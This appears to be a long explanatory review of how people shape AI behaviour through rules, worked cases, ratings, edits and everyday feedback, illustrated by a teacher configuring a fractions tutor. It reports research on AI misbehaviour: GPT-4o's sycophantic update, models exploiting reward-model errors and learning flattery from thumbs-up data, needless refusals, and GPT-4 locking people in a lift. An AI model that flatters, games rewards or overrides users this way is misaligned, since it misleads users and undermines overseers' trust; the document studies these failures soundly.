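Suppose a pupil asks the tutor for help with 2/3 + 1/4. The tutor converts both fractions to twelfths, adds them and gives 11/12. The teacher criticises the reply for doing the pupil's homework, and the tool drafts a principle: "When a pupil asks for help with a problem, give a hint and never state the final answer." She rewinds the conversation, and the tutor now asks which number both 3 and 4 divide into, as she wanted.

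She then tries the case of the boy close to tears, who writes, "Is it 11/12?" The tutor gives him another hint, so he concludes that he is wrong again. The teacher had been thinking of pupils who want the answer and had overlooked those who have already found it. She changes the rule: "Give hints, not the answer, until the pupil proposes one. Then tell him plainly whether it is right."

A third pupil can exploit this version by typing "10/12? 11/12? 12/12?" until the tutor says yes. The teacher considers having the tutor ask for working before it confirms an answer, but then the boy in tears would have to explain himself before hearing that he was right. She decides that a pupil who has shown working at any point in the conversation gets a straight answer, while one who has only guessed must first explain his method.

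After each change she should rerun the earlier conversations, because a revision that fixes the third may make the first worse. She should also keep all three conversations with the rule, so that anyone who later wonders whether "showing working" includes a photo of a crossed-out page can see what she was trying to prevent.

### Labelling, keyword rules and prompting compared

Users can also teach a model by labelling examples or listing words to look for. Wang and colleagues compared these methods with prompting in a study of 37 non-programmers who built filters for YouTube comments. For labelling, participants marked comments "Keep" or "Remove", and the system repeatedly selected comments whose predicted labels were least certain. For keyword rules, they combined lists of words, for example to remove comments that contained both an insult and a political term unless they mentioned gun rights.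 For prompting, they described unwanted comments in ordinary language and GPT-4 applied the description.

The three methods did not differ significantly in accuracy, the share of comments on which the filter matched the participant's own labels. But participants wanted to keep about 65 of every 100 comments, so a filter that removed nothing would have been about 65% accurate. Two other measures are more informative. Precision is the share of removed comments that the participant wanted removed, and recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. The F1 score combines them:

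F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Prompting had 21 percentage points higher recall than labelling and 23 points higher than keyword rules. Its precision was about the same as that of keyword rules, so it also had the best F1 score, and it reached almost all of that score in the first five minutes. Participants read an average of 53 comments when prompting, compared with about 130 with each of the other methods, so they saw much less abuse.

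Even so, participants' rankings showed no clear favourite among the methods. The method they found easiest depended on how well they could already say what they wanted, and each method made refinement hard for a different reason.

| Method | Easiest when the user | Why refinement stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | recognises unwanted comments but cannot define them | Users could not tell which labels had caused a mistake |
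| Keyword rules | wants to block a particular topic or event | Users could see which words triggered a removal, but harmless comments used them too |
| Prompting | can describe a general category, such as hate speech | GPT-4 interpreted descriptions too broadly, and changes to the wording had unpredictable effects |

Participants who used prompting struggled to get GPT-4 to tell a mild insult from a serious attack, or a threat from an innocent use of the word "shoot". One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, and the filter still let it through. Refining the existing categories of unwanted comment took more thought, and participants tended to add new ones instead. As a result, the filters caught more unwanted comments but did not get better at leaving harmless ones up. When descriptions failed, many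 participants put lists of words or example comments into their prompts.

The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably follow such prompts more closely. It would still have to guess which comments a particular user considers harmful rather than just rude. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and their task was easier than the teacher's because a filter only has to keep or remove a comment, while a tutor has to compose a reply.

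### Drafting rules from cases in a group

Several people with relevant expertise can draft rules together, and researchers often call the resulting document a policy. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 workshops, organised with OpenAI in early 2024, in which nine mental health experts worked on how a model should respond to people seeking help. Over 15 weeks, the experts sorted example requests and wrote rules, but had no model that followed their drafts. One warned that a good-looking rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts also spent a lot of time on wording.

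Example conversations helped more. After reading a message about dark thoughts, one expert pointed out that the model should ask how severe they were, how long they had lasted and who could support the person. Another noticed the same mistake in case after case and concluded that a rule was needed to prevent it. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper evidently about the same workshops, recommends drafting roughly, testing early and polishing later. It suggests that teachers could work this way when adapting a model for local schools.

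PolicyPad puts the draft in a shared document with a private sidebar for each participant. In the sidebar, participants can open a case, see how a model following the current draft replies, and continue the conversation to look for problems. They can also bring the case into the shared document and rewrite the reply as a group. The system then suggests a rule based on their edits, much as ConstitutionMaker does with a rewritten reply.

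The researchers tested PolicyPad with 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts in eight small groups. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler shared editor that had a chatbot beside it. The researchers then compared the groups' statements with OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules and with principles from earlier workshops with lawyers. They found 40 new statements (52%) with PolicyPad and 10 (18%) with the simpler editor. One legal group wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. A mental health group wanted it to give crisis numbers with little surrounding text.

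New rules are not necessarily better. When experts rated the policies of another group in their field, their ratings of importance and agreement did not differ significantly. Novelty was also hard to judge, and the two researchers who made the final decisions initially agreed only moderately (kappa 0.41). The groups accepted every rule that PolicyPad suggested, including some that one participant considered imperfect, and members seldom challenged one another. The language model may therefore have supplied some of the novelty, and members may have agreed partly out of politeness. Half of the mental health experts had also taken part in the earlier workshops, where participants' feedback helped the researchers develop the tool.

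### Finding cases that no rule covers

A group that works from a handful of cases may never notice what those cases leave out. In *Policy Maps*, Lam, Bigham and colleagues (2025) address this by plotting a large set of cases, each an input and the model's output, as dots on a map with similar cases close together. The user groups related cases under a concept, which she defines in words, and writes if-then rules about concepts. A cluster that no rule covers may be a gap in the rules.

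In the researchers' invented example, a policy designer finds a cluster about land disputes that no rule covers and creates the concept "Disputed Territories". A search for similar cases also returns historical conflicts, so the designer narrows the definition to current ones. The designer then writes a rule telling the model to take a neutral stance and avoid violent descriptions.

Lam and colleagues tried the method with 12 Apple employees who worked on AI safety and policy. Participants had to write rules for an imaginary feature that summarises emails and text messages, using 400 messages written to provoke bad summaries. They first looked for gaps in an existing list of harms, and four of them found none. With the map, all 12 found gaps, and together they wrote 24 policies. One participant realised that blocking violent content could hide a threat from the person it was aimed at, and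 wrote a rule to show the summary with a warning.

Everyone used the map after already spending time thinking about gaps, and there was no comparison group. The study therefore shows that specialists could find gaps with the map, but not how many they would have found without it.

If-then rules also depend on the model recognising when the "if" part applies. Lam and colleagues tested this on ten concepts from the study, including animal cruelty and medical advice. The system found 99% of the messages that belonged to a concept, but about a third of the messages it selected did not belong. Those errors are acceptable in a search, where the user can discard the wrong results, but a rule that automatically blocked every match would block many harmless messages. Similarly, a tutor with a rule about pupils in distress might console one who writes "fractions are killing me".

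### When readers interpret a rule differently

Some of these mistakes come from the wording of a rule rather than from the model that applies it. For example, the rule "If a user asks a medical question, recommend a doctor" could apply to every question about medicine or only to requests for advice. Writers often don't notice such ambiguity because they know what they meant.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests, each forcing a choice between two values. In one, a user meeting the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Three LLM judges then decided by majority whether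 replies from five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec.

If only one model breaks a rule, the model is probably at fault, but if five models give different replies and all of them fail, the rules may leave no acceptable reply. Counting replies as failures when the judges found their compliance unclear, all five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The researchers examined examples and found contradictions and ambiguous wording in the Model Spec. For instance, some requests could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, so helping would break the safety rules and refusing would break the principle "assume best intentions".

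Models can repeatedly fail to follow a rule even when its text is clear. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec includes principles such as "no topic is off limits". Zhang and colleagues treat this as a conflict with the principle of factual accuracy, but the models may just have disobeyed a clear rule. The percentages come from requests designed to cause conflict, so they do not show how often the rules fail in ordinary use.

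The judges also often disagreed with each other. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of replies, and a version of kappa for three raters was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the reply because nothing in it was false. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Claude flagged more replies overall, but it was not always the stricter judge.

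Developers who train a model with LLM judges pass on to it the differences in how those judges interpret a rule. For example, two judges might disagree about whether a tutor's reply that stops at 8/12 + 3/12 breaks a teacher's rule against giving away answers. One accepts the reply because it leaves out the final answer, while the other rejects it because the pupil has only a simple addition left to do. The teacher can settle the matter by adding the reply to the rule as an example of what she does or does not allow.

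He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrow two methods from law for making models interpret rules more consistently. One is to revise a rule until a panel of models agrees more closely on its meaning, much as government agencies turn vague laws into precise regulations. The other is to tell the models how to interpret rules, as legal conventions do for judges. Both methods made the models' judgements more consistent on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chats. However, the models can agree on an interpretation that the rule's author did not intend, so someone still has to check it with the author.

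Researchers can also look for contradictions in the text itself. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) used a language model to extract 405 rules from the Model Spec and compare related rules of equal authority. The researchers confirmed five inconsistencies by hand and reported them to the developers, who responded positively. The method may have missed others, but the small number fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that most disagreements between judges came from different interpretations.

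### General principles, specific rules and worked cases

General principles can cover situations that their writers did not foresee. "Be honest and kind to struggling pupils" applies to a boy in tears even if the teacher never thought of him, while "never state the final answer" leads a tutor to withhold an answer he needs. He and colleagues note that lawmakers leave some wording open for the same reason, but argue that broad standards are riskier for AI models, because courts have precedents and appeals to keep interpretation in check and training a model involves nothing comparable. In their example, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. When told of a deadly epidemic outside, it locked a couple in the lift for their safety, although it later released them.

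Specific rules are easier to check and work well when there is a right answer. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections into small programs that work out values from medical trial data. After simulated expert corrections on 299 questions, the system's F1 score for these values rose from 77.9% to 84.9% on 1,201 other questions. A teacher seldom has reference answers to check her corrections against, so she has to judge for herself whether a rule works on new cases. Long lists of specific rules also conflict more often, and Petridis and colleagues warn that a model may stop applying older principles as new ones accumulate.

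Worked cases can show where a boundary lies when the user cannot describe it. Lam and colleagues compare this approach to case law, where judges decide new cases by looking at earlier ones. But a case does not show which of its features mattered. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study worried that if all the comments he labelled happened to mention Texas, the system would learn to remove comments about Texas. A tutor given only the teacher's three conversations might likewise learn to confirm correct answers about fractions but keep withholding them in geometry.

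The three forms can make up for one another's weaknesses. The teacher could state the purpose, that pupils should do their own thinking and hear the truth about their work. She could then add the rule about when to confirm an answer, and attach the three conversations with a note on what mattered in each. Lawmakers leave a similar record of their debates, which courts can consult when a law is unclear. He and colleagues point out that written principles for AI usually lack such a record. The evidence for combining the three forms is indirect. Wang and colleagues' participants turned to word lists and examples when their descriptions failed, but their filters still stopped improving.

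## Collecting ratings, edits and feedback from everyday use

A teacher who can't put a rule into words can still react to her tutor's replies, and a developer can train on those reactions. The developer can ask her to compare or rate replies, which takes up her time, or record what people do while they use the tutor, such as editing its drafts, complaining when it misunderstands them, or tapping a thumbs-up. This everyday feedback takes almost no extra time, but people give it to get something done, so the developer has to guess what it implies about the model. Much of it would also come from the pupils, who may want exactly the answers that the teacher wants the tutor to hold back.

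### Making long replies easier to compare

When two replies are each several paragraphs long, the reader has to remember both and work out where they differ, and many people skim. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface that does part of this comparison for the reader.

DxHF uses GPT-4 to split every sentence into claims that each hold one piece of information, keeping the original words where possible. A sentence about an actor who "has written and directed two short films" becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them. A second model then scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and DxHF shows the less relevant claims in paler grey. It also draws lines between similar claims in the two replies and labels each line with a keyword. The user can sort the claims by relevance, point at one to see where it came from, or close the display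 and read the original replies.

Suppose two tutoring replies both explain that 3 and 4 divide into 12, but only one states that the sum is 11/12. DxHF would link the shared explanation and leave the answer unlinked, so a tired teacher would be more likely to notice it.

The researchers had 160 people choose the more helpful of two replies in five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the existing label in a public dataset of crowdworkers' preferences. Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary display and 66.3% with DxHF, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, which the abstract rounds to 5%. Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

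Across 1,000 comparisons, DxHF would therefore yield 47 more correct labels and take five more hours of work. Each additional correct label would take about 6.4 minutes and cost roughly £1.28 at the study's pay rate of £6 for about half an hour.

DxHF is probably cheaper than asking more people and taking the majority answer. If three raters were each right 61.6% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 67.1% of the time, slightly better than one person with DxHF. But two more people would have to read every pair. The study excluded anyone who spent under 10 seconds on a response, so the extra raters would add at least 20 seconds and probably much more. Raters also tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, which makes a majority less accurate than this calculation suggests.

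The full interface helped most when people were unsure, with a gain of 6.4 points among the 138 participants who were not fully certain of their answers. Several participants said they would use it for complicated questions and the plain display for simple ones, so a developer could offer it only when a user hesitates. In a smaller test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the shading, but these differences are too small to show which feature matters more.

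The study used ten everyday questions and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with a crowd, so the result does not show that DxHF helps users express preferences that differ from the crowd's. Shi and colleagues observe that DxHF moved people towards the consensus, and they acknowledge that the model could introduce its own bias when it chooses what to emphasise. They also consider the interface unsuited to judging tone or coherence, so a teacher who cares how a reply would sound to a discouraged pupil would do better to read the whole reply.

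Developers can also get more comparisons from each reading by asking raters to rank several replies. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six feedback interfaces, including InstructGPT's, in which raters ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of *K* replies contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four replies give six pairs and nine give 36. Because these pairs overlap heavily, InstructGPT's developers trained on all the pairs from a prompt together to keep the model from overfitting to them. DxHF lacks the separate keys for a tie and for "can't tell" that an older interface for comparing video clips had.

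### Rating scales and raters who disagree

Ratings can record that two replies are both bad, whereas a comparison shows only which one a person liked better. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested how the design of ratings affects the trained model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five replies that a model without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness.

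Of the replies that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 21% as toxic. Separate scores revealed this overlap, which a single overall choice would have hidden. Most replies had about three raters, who gave different scores around 85% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with DPO on different versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with human experts 85% of the time in a check, scored the results. The table gives the average change in toxicity compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

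| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Ratings reduced to agree or disagree | −0.198 |
| Average of each reply's ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than the two-point version, and keeping every rating reduced it 53% more than majority voting. Part of these gaps may come from the amount of data. The two-point version dropped all neutral ratings, and training only on unanimous replies would have left roughly 15% of the replies. Averaging also did much better than majority voting, and this comparison is fairer because both methods leave at most one rating per reply. Unlike a majority vote, an average still reflects dissenting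 ratings.

Everyone in the study rated on a five-point scale, and the researchers made the shorter scales by merging those answers. The result therefore shows what a developer loses by discarding detail, but people might answer differently if they were given only two options. Lowering toxicity is also a different goal from doing what a particular rater wanted. Men found the same replies less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings were slightly more toxic, by 0.035. A rater who tolerates rudeness well might find the least toxic model too cautious.

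*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from keeping raters' disagreements. It describes how Meta trained the models behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three people judged how engaging the replies in each pair were. Reward models trained on every judgement, on one random judgement per pair, or only on unanimous judgements all predicted unanimous verdicts about 71% of the time, compared with 67% before training. When the researchers tested the models on single judgements instead, training seemed to make almost no difference.

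That test used unanimous cases, so it couldn't measure whether a model had learned a minority's view. A teacher with her own tutor needs a test that counts her view even if others disagree. She could judge some pairs twice, a week apart, and build the test from those on which she gave the same answer both times.

### What an edit teaches

A user who edits a model's email draft before sending it gives feedback without being asked. She has a reason to edit carefully, because the message goes out under her name. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a developer can use the same edit in three ways.

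Suppose the tutor drafts feedback for a pupil: "The answer is 11/12, because 8/12 + 3/12 = 11/12." The teacher changes it to "Your twelfths are right. What do 8 and 3 make?" The developer can treat her version as an example for the model to imitate. The two versions also form a preference pair, with hers preferred. The developer can also use the amount she changed as a penalty that the model is trained to reduce. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

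Each use goes wrong under different conditions. Imitation works well if users turn drafts into what they really want, but many people fix the worst sentence and send the rest. Misra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error left after unlimited training data is at most a multiple of

(1 − γ) · *D*

where γ is the lowest probability that the user rewrites a draft into the ideal version, and *D* is the distance between the original model's behaviour and the ideal. If the teacher always edits thoroughly, γ is 1 and this error disappears. If she usually stops halfway, more of her edits will not remove it. Preference pairs avoid the problem, because a half-finished edit is still better than the draft. But they need to cover the kinds of reply that the trained model might produce. Learning from the cost works best when a simple rule can predict how much a user will change.

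The researchers tested the first two uses with a language model playing the user. This simulated user had hidden preferences, such as bullet points for one kind of article and a question-and-answer format for another. A thorough editor applied all of them, and a partial editor applied some. After training on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, each model wrote 200 new texts for a thorough editor. The table shows the edit distance divided by the length of the draft. Lower is better, and the ratio can exceed 1 when the editor adds a lot of text.

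| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating edited versions | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

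As the theory predicts, imitation hardly helped with summaries when the edits were partial. Training on preference pairs alone made summaries worse than no training in one case. The researchers had noticed that DPO tended to make models repeat themselves. Combining the two methods was far better for summaries but not for emails. The method in the last row keeps all the trained models and gradually favours whichever one the user edits least. It wasn't the best in any column, but it never did badly.

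No real person took part, and few users will ever supply 10,000 edits. Real edits are also more ambiguous. A teacher may change a draft because the school trip has moved to Thursday, which has nothing to do with the model's writing. She may leave a poor draft alone because she decided to phone the parent instead, and the developer would record an edit distance of zero. Edit distance also ignores importance. Deleting "not" from "do not give him the answer" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a new greeting and sign-off might change ten words.

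### Complaints during a conversation

Chatbot users usually have no draft to edit, so they tell the chatbot what was wrong with its reply. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied this feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains everyday use of GPT models, while LMSYS comes from a site where people try out and compare models. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, looking for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing.

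In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Praise was rare. A complaint such as "label the y-axis" can show the developer exactly what the user expected, but complaints are hard to find automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

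Users' praise was a poor guide to whether the model had behaved well. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random requests. Some users thanked the model for doing something it should have refused, or encouraged it to go further.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, write new replies to requests that had led to complaints. In one version it was given only the original request, and in the other it was also given the first reply and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 20,000 such replies and compared them with models trained on new replies to random requests. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written for the purpose, and WildBench, which has longer,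 more complex requests from real users.

Training on replies that took the complaint into account raised MT-Bench scores in three of four comparisons and lowered WildBench scores in all four. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.19 after training on random requests. On WildBench it scored 23.4 instead of 28.7, which was below the 26.0 it scored before any training. Mistral went from 5.96 to 6.32 on MT-Bench and from 56.2 to 31.8 on WildBench.

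Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow these requests less closely. Another of their results suggests that the rewritten replies were no better than replies written from scratch. Even when given the complaint, a reward model favoured the rewritten version only 48% of the time for LMSYS and 44% for WildChat.

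Neither benchmark measured whether the new model suited the people who had complained. A user who wanted shorter answers might have been happier with a model that lost points on WildBench. The study does show that repairing a reply for one user can make a model worse at other tasks. A developer who trains the tutor on "just tell me the answer" will have the same problem, and the pupil's complaint also contradicts the teacher.

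### Thumbs up and other signs of approval

A thumbs-up takes one tap, and a popular product collects enormous numbers of them. To use these ratings for its chat characters, Meta's team trained models to predict several signals from a conversation and a reply, including whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would write again within ten minutes. Developers can then score new replies by predicted approval, without waiting for users to react.

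Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these predictions unsuitable as a direct training target:

- Users seldom rewarded a clarifying question and saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- They often tapped it at the end of a conversation, when characters were saying thank you and good night, so the predictor learned to reward flattery.
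- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation.

The first bias would be especially harmful in a tutor, whose job is to ask questions. If pupils reward only messages that do their homework for them, training on their approval will teach the tutor to do it. Another weakness of the ten-minute signal is that it counts users who write back to complain as having continued.

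In the end, Meta's team used two of the predictors only to help choose training examples from several candidate replies. They did most of the optimisation with reward models trained on annotators' preferences, which also failed when the team optimised against them too heavily. Their twelfth model version won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor according to the reward model for user conversations, but only 43.7% according to another based on internal conversations. In a week-long trial with real users, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. This version also used far more emojis. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model may be exploiting errors in the reward model.

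Their goal throughout was engagement, and the best versions raised it by up to 19.4% on the same measure. But longer conversations don't show that users got what they wanted. For example, someone who means to chat for ten minutes but stays for an hour raises engagement, even though she didn't do what she intended.

### When users thank a model for failing

If a model keeps training on users' reactions, its errors in reading them can build up. Kongsilp (2026) studied this in *Learning through Discernment*, using a model small enough to run on a phone. In most experiments, the model shopped for simulated customers in an online store, attempting 30 tasks a day. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Each morning it took an exam, scored from 0 to 100, on 50 tasks it never trained on.

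When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model improved from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first but then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp also built a separate judge, a small language model that read only the customer's request and reaction.

One version of this judge treated politeness as success. It gave the top score when a customer who had asked for loafers and received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. In three of five runs, the model learned from one to three such messages on the first night. By the next day, these models scored between 0 and 3 and had mostly stopped completing purchases.

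An improved version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. This test was rather easy, because Kongsilp had built the new version after seeing the failure and had included an almost identical farewell in its instructions. In new runs, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single misread farewell.

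The four successful models then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although the lessons they learned from were still mostly correct. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons. A strict judge discards most reactions because most contain little information about the result, so a developer who wants clean feedback from everyday use may not get enough of it.

A last experiment used simulated customer service, where customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking. The judge classified customers' reactions correctly, but in 80% of the cases it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. No method of interpreting reactions can fix this, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. The same problem arises when a pupil thanks a tutor for a clear but wrong explanation.

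The simulation shows that misreading a handful of polite thanks as signs of success can ruin a model that learns every night. It doesn't measure how often real users thank a model after it fails, because all the customers were simulated and Kongsilp decided in advance how often those in the shop would be polite about a failure.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user approval contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT. OpenAI described the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

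On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or candour. According to the second post, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI recognised that this could be dangerous for people who were unwell or had come to depend on the chatbot.

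The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including newer data and better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes rate agreeable replies more highly. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

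Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and in trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations that informed the release decision measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

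By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

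The user trials could not have caught the problem, because they relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. People who reward flattery when rating single replies will probably also prefer a flattering model in a short trial. The testers who noticed something wrong were judging the model's behaviour, while the trials measured whether people enjoyed using the model.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Research on other human feedback suggests that people do prefer agreement, but fairly weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons, using a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less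 agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and in the rest the two replies were equally agreeable. That difference of 10.6 percentage points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare models, and 1.5 in a dataset that deliberately sampled people with diverse values in five countries.

Much of this agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had stated a correct fact. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred reply was still more agreeable in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 points, but slightly less agreeable in the five-country dataset, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that whether human feedback pushes models towards flattery depends on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

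Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a model trains on it. In Anthropic's dataset, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A standard reward model that learned this preference would score an agreeable reply about 0.36 points above an equally good but less agreeable one. If a developer generates several replies and always keeps the highest-scoring one, the most agreeable reply wins whenever the replies are otherwise equally good. The model therefore learns to agree even in cases where the raters preferred candour. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which slows the shift towards agreement but doesn't reverse it.

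Replacing people with an LLM judge doesn't remove the risk of inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. Emphasising these values raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. They also found that giving a model a profile of its user raised the rate more, which is a particular problem for personalised models.

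### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Cost to the user | What it covers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies | Reading both; DxHF added 18 seconds | Only replies the developer shows | Skimming, or a forced choice where the user has no preference |
| Rating on a scale | Reading one reply and scoring each quality | Only replies the developer shows, but can mark all of them as bad | People use the scale differently, and majority votes erase minority views |
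| Edit | None beyond the user's own work | Drafts the user chooses to fix | Partial edits, or changes unrelated to the model |
| Complaint in conversation | A sentence | Most long conversations, but little praise | Software misses it, or the repair suits only that request |
| Thumbs up or down | One tap | Mainly final answers and goodbyes | Rewards flattery, completed answers and polite failure |
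| Continuing to chat | None | Every conversation | Counts frustration as interest |

Signals that take users little effort, such as a thumbs-down, are safer for finding problems than for training. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, even though it doesn't show what. If 20 pupils gave a thumbs-down to the tutor's hints about fractions, the teacher could read those conversations. She might find some hints confusing and rewrite them. In other conversations, the pupils may just have wanted the answer, and she could mark the tutor's reply as correct. The developer would then train on her edits and ratings, but not on the pupils' ratings.

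## Training on what users said, and checking for unwanted changes

By now the teacher has a rule about hints, three worked conversations, a folder of edited replies and a few hundred comparisons. Her developer can use this material to change the tutor in several ways. Some leave the model's weights unchanged and can be undone by deleting a line of text. Others change the weights, which can also alter behaviour that neither the teacher nor the developer was thinking about. For instance, a tutor trained to sound kinder may start agreeing with wrong answers.

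| Route | What the user supplies | Main cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A few sentences, or a profile | The model rereads the text in every conversation | Delete the text |
| Controls that steer the model as it writes | Slider positions | Access to the model's internal workings, and a wait after each change | Return the sliders to zero |
| Reward model prompted with the user's words | A rule or a recorded dialogue | Extra computing for every reply it scores | Change the words, and retrain any model already fine-tuned on the scores |
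| DPO | Preference pairs, often thousands | Collecting the pairs, then a training run | Restore a saved copy of the model |
| Personalised fine-tuning | Preference pairs, with a record of who chose | Feedback from many users, then a training run | Switch the user to the generic setting, or restore a saved copy |
| Training on principles | As few as ten written rules | Generating and comparing many replies, then training | Restore a saved copy |

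Restoring a saved copy of the model removes everything it learned after that copy was saved. If the teacher regrets five of her 500 comparisons, the developer has to drop those five and train again on the rest.

### Prompting or fine-tuning

A system prompt is the natural thing to try first, because the teacher can write it herself and see the effect at once. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two versions of the prompt. One described the user's age, gender, employment and similar facts. The other added a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. The teacher's profile might say that she likes short hints and dislikes praise for wrong answers.

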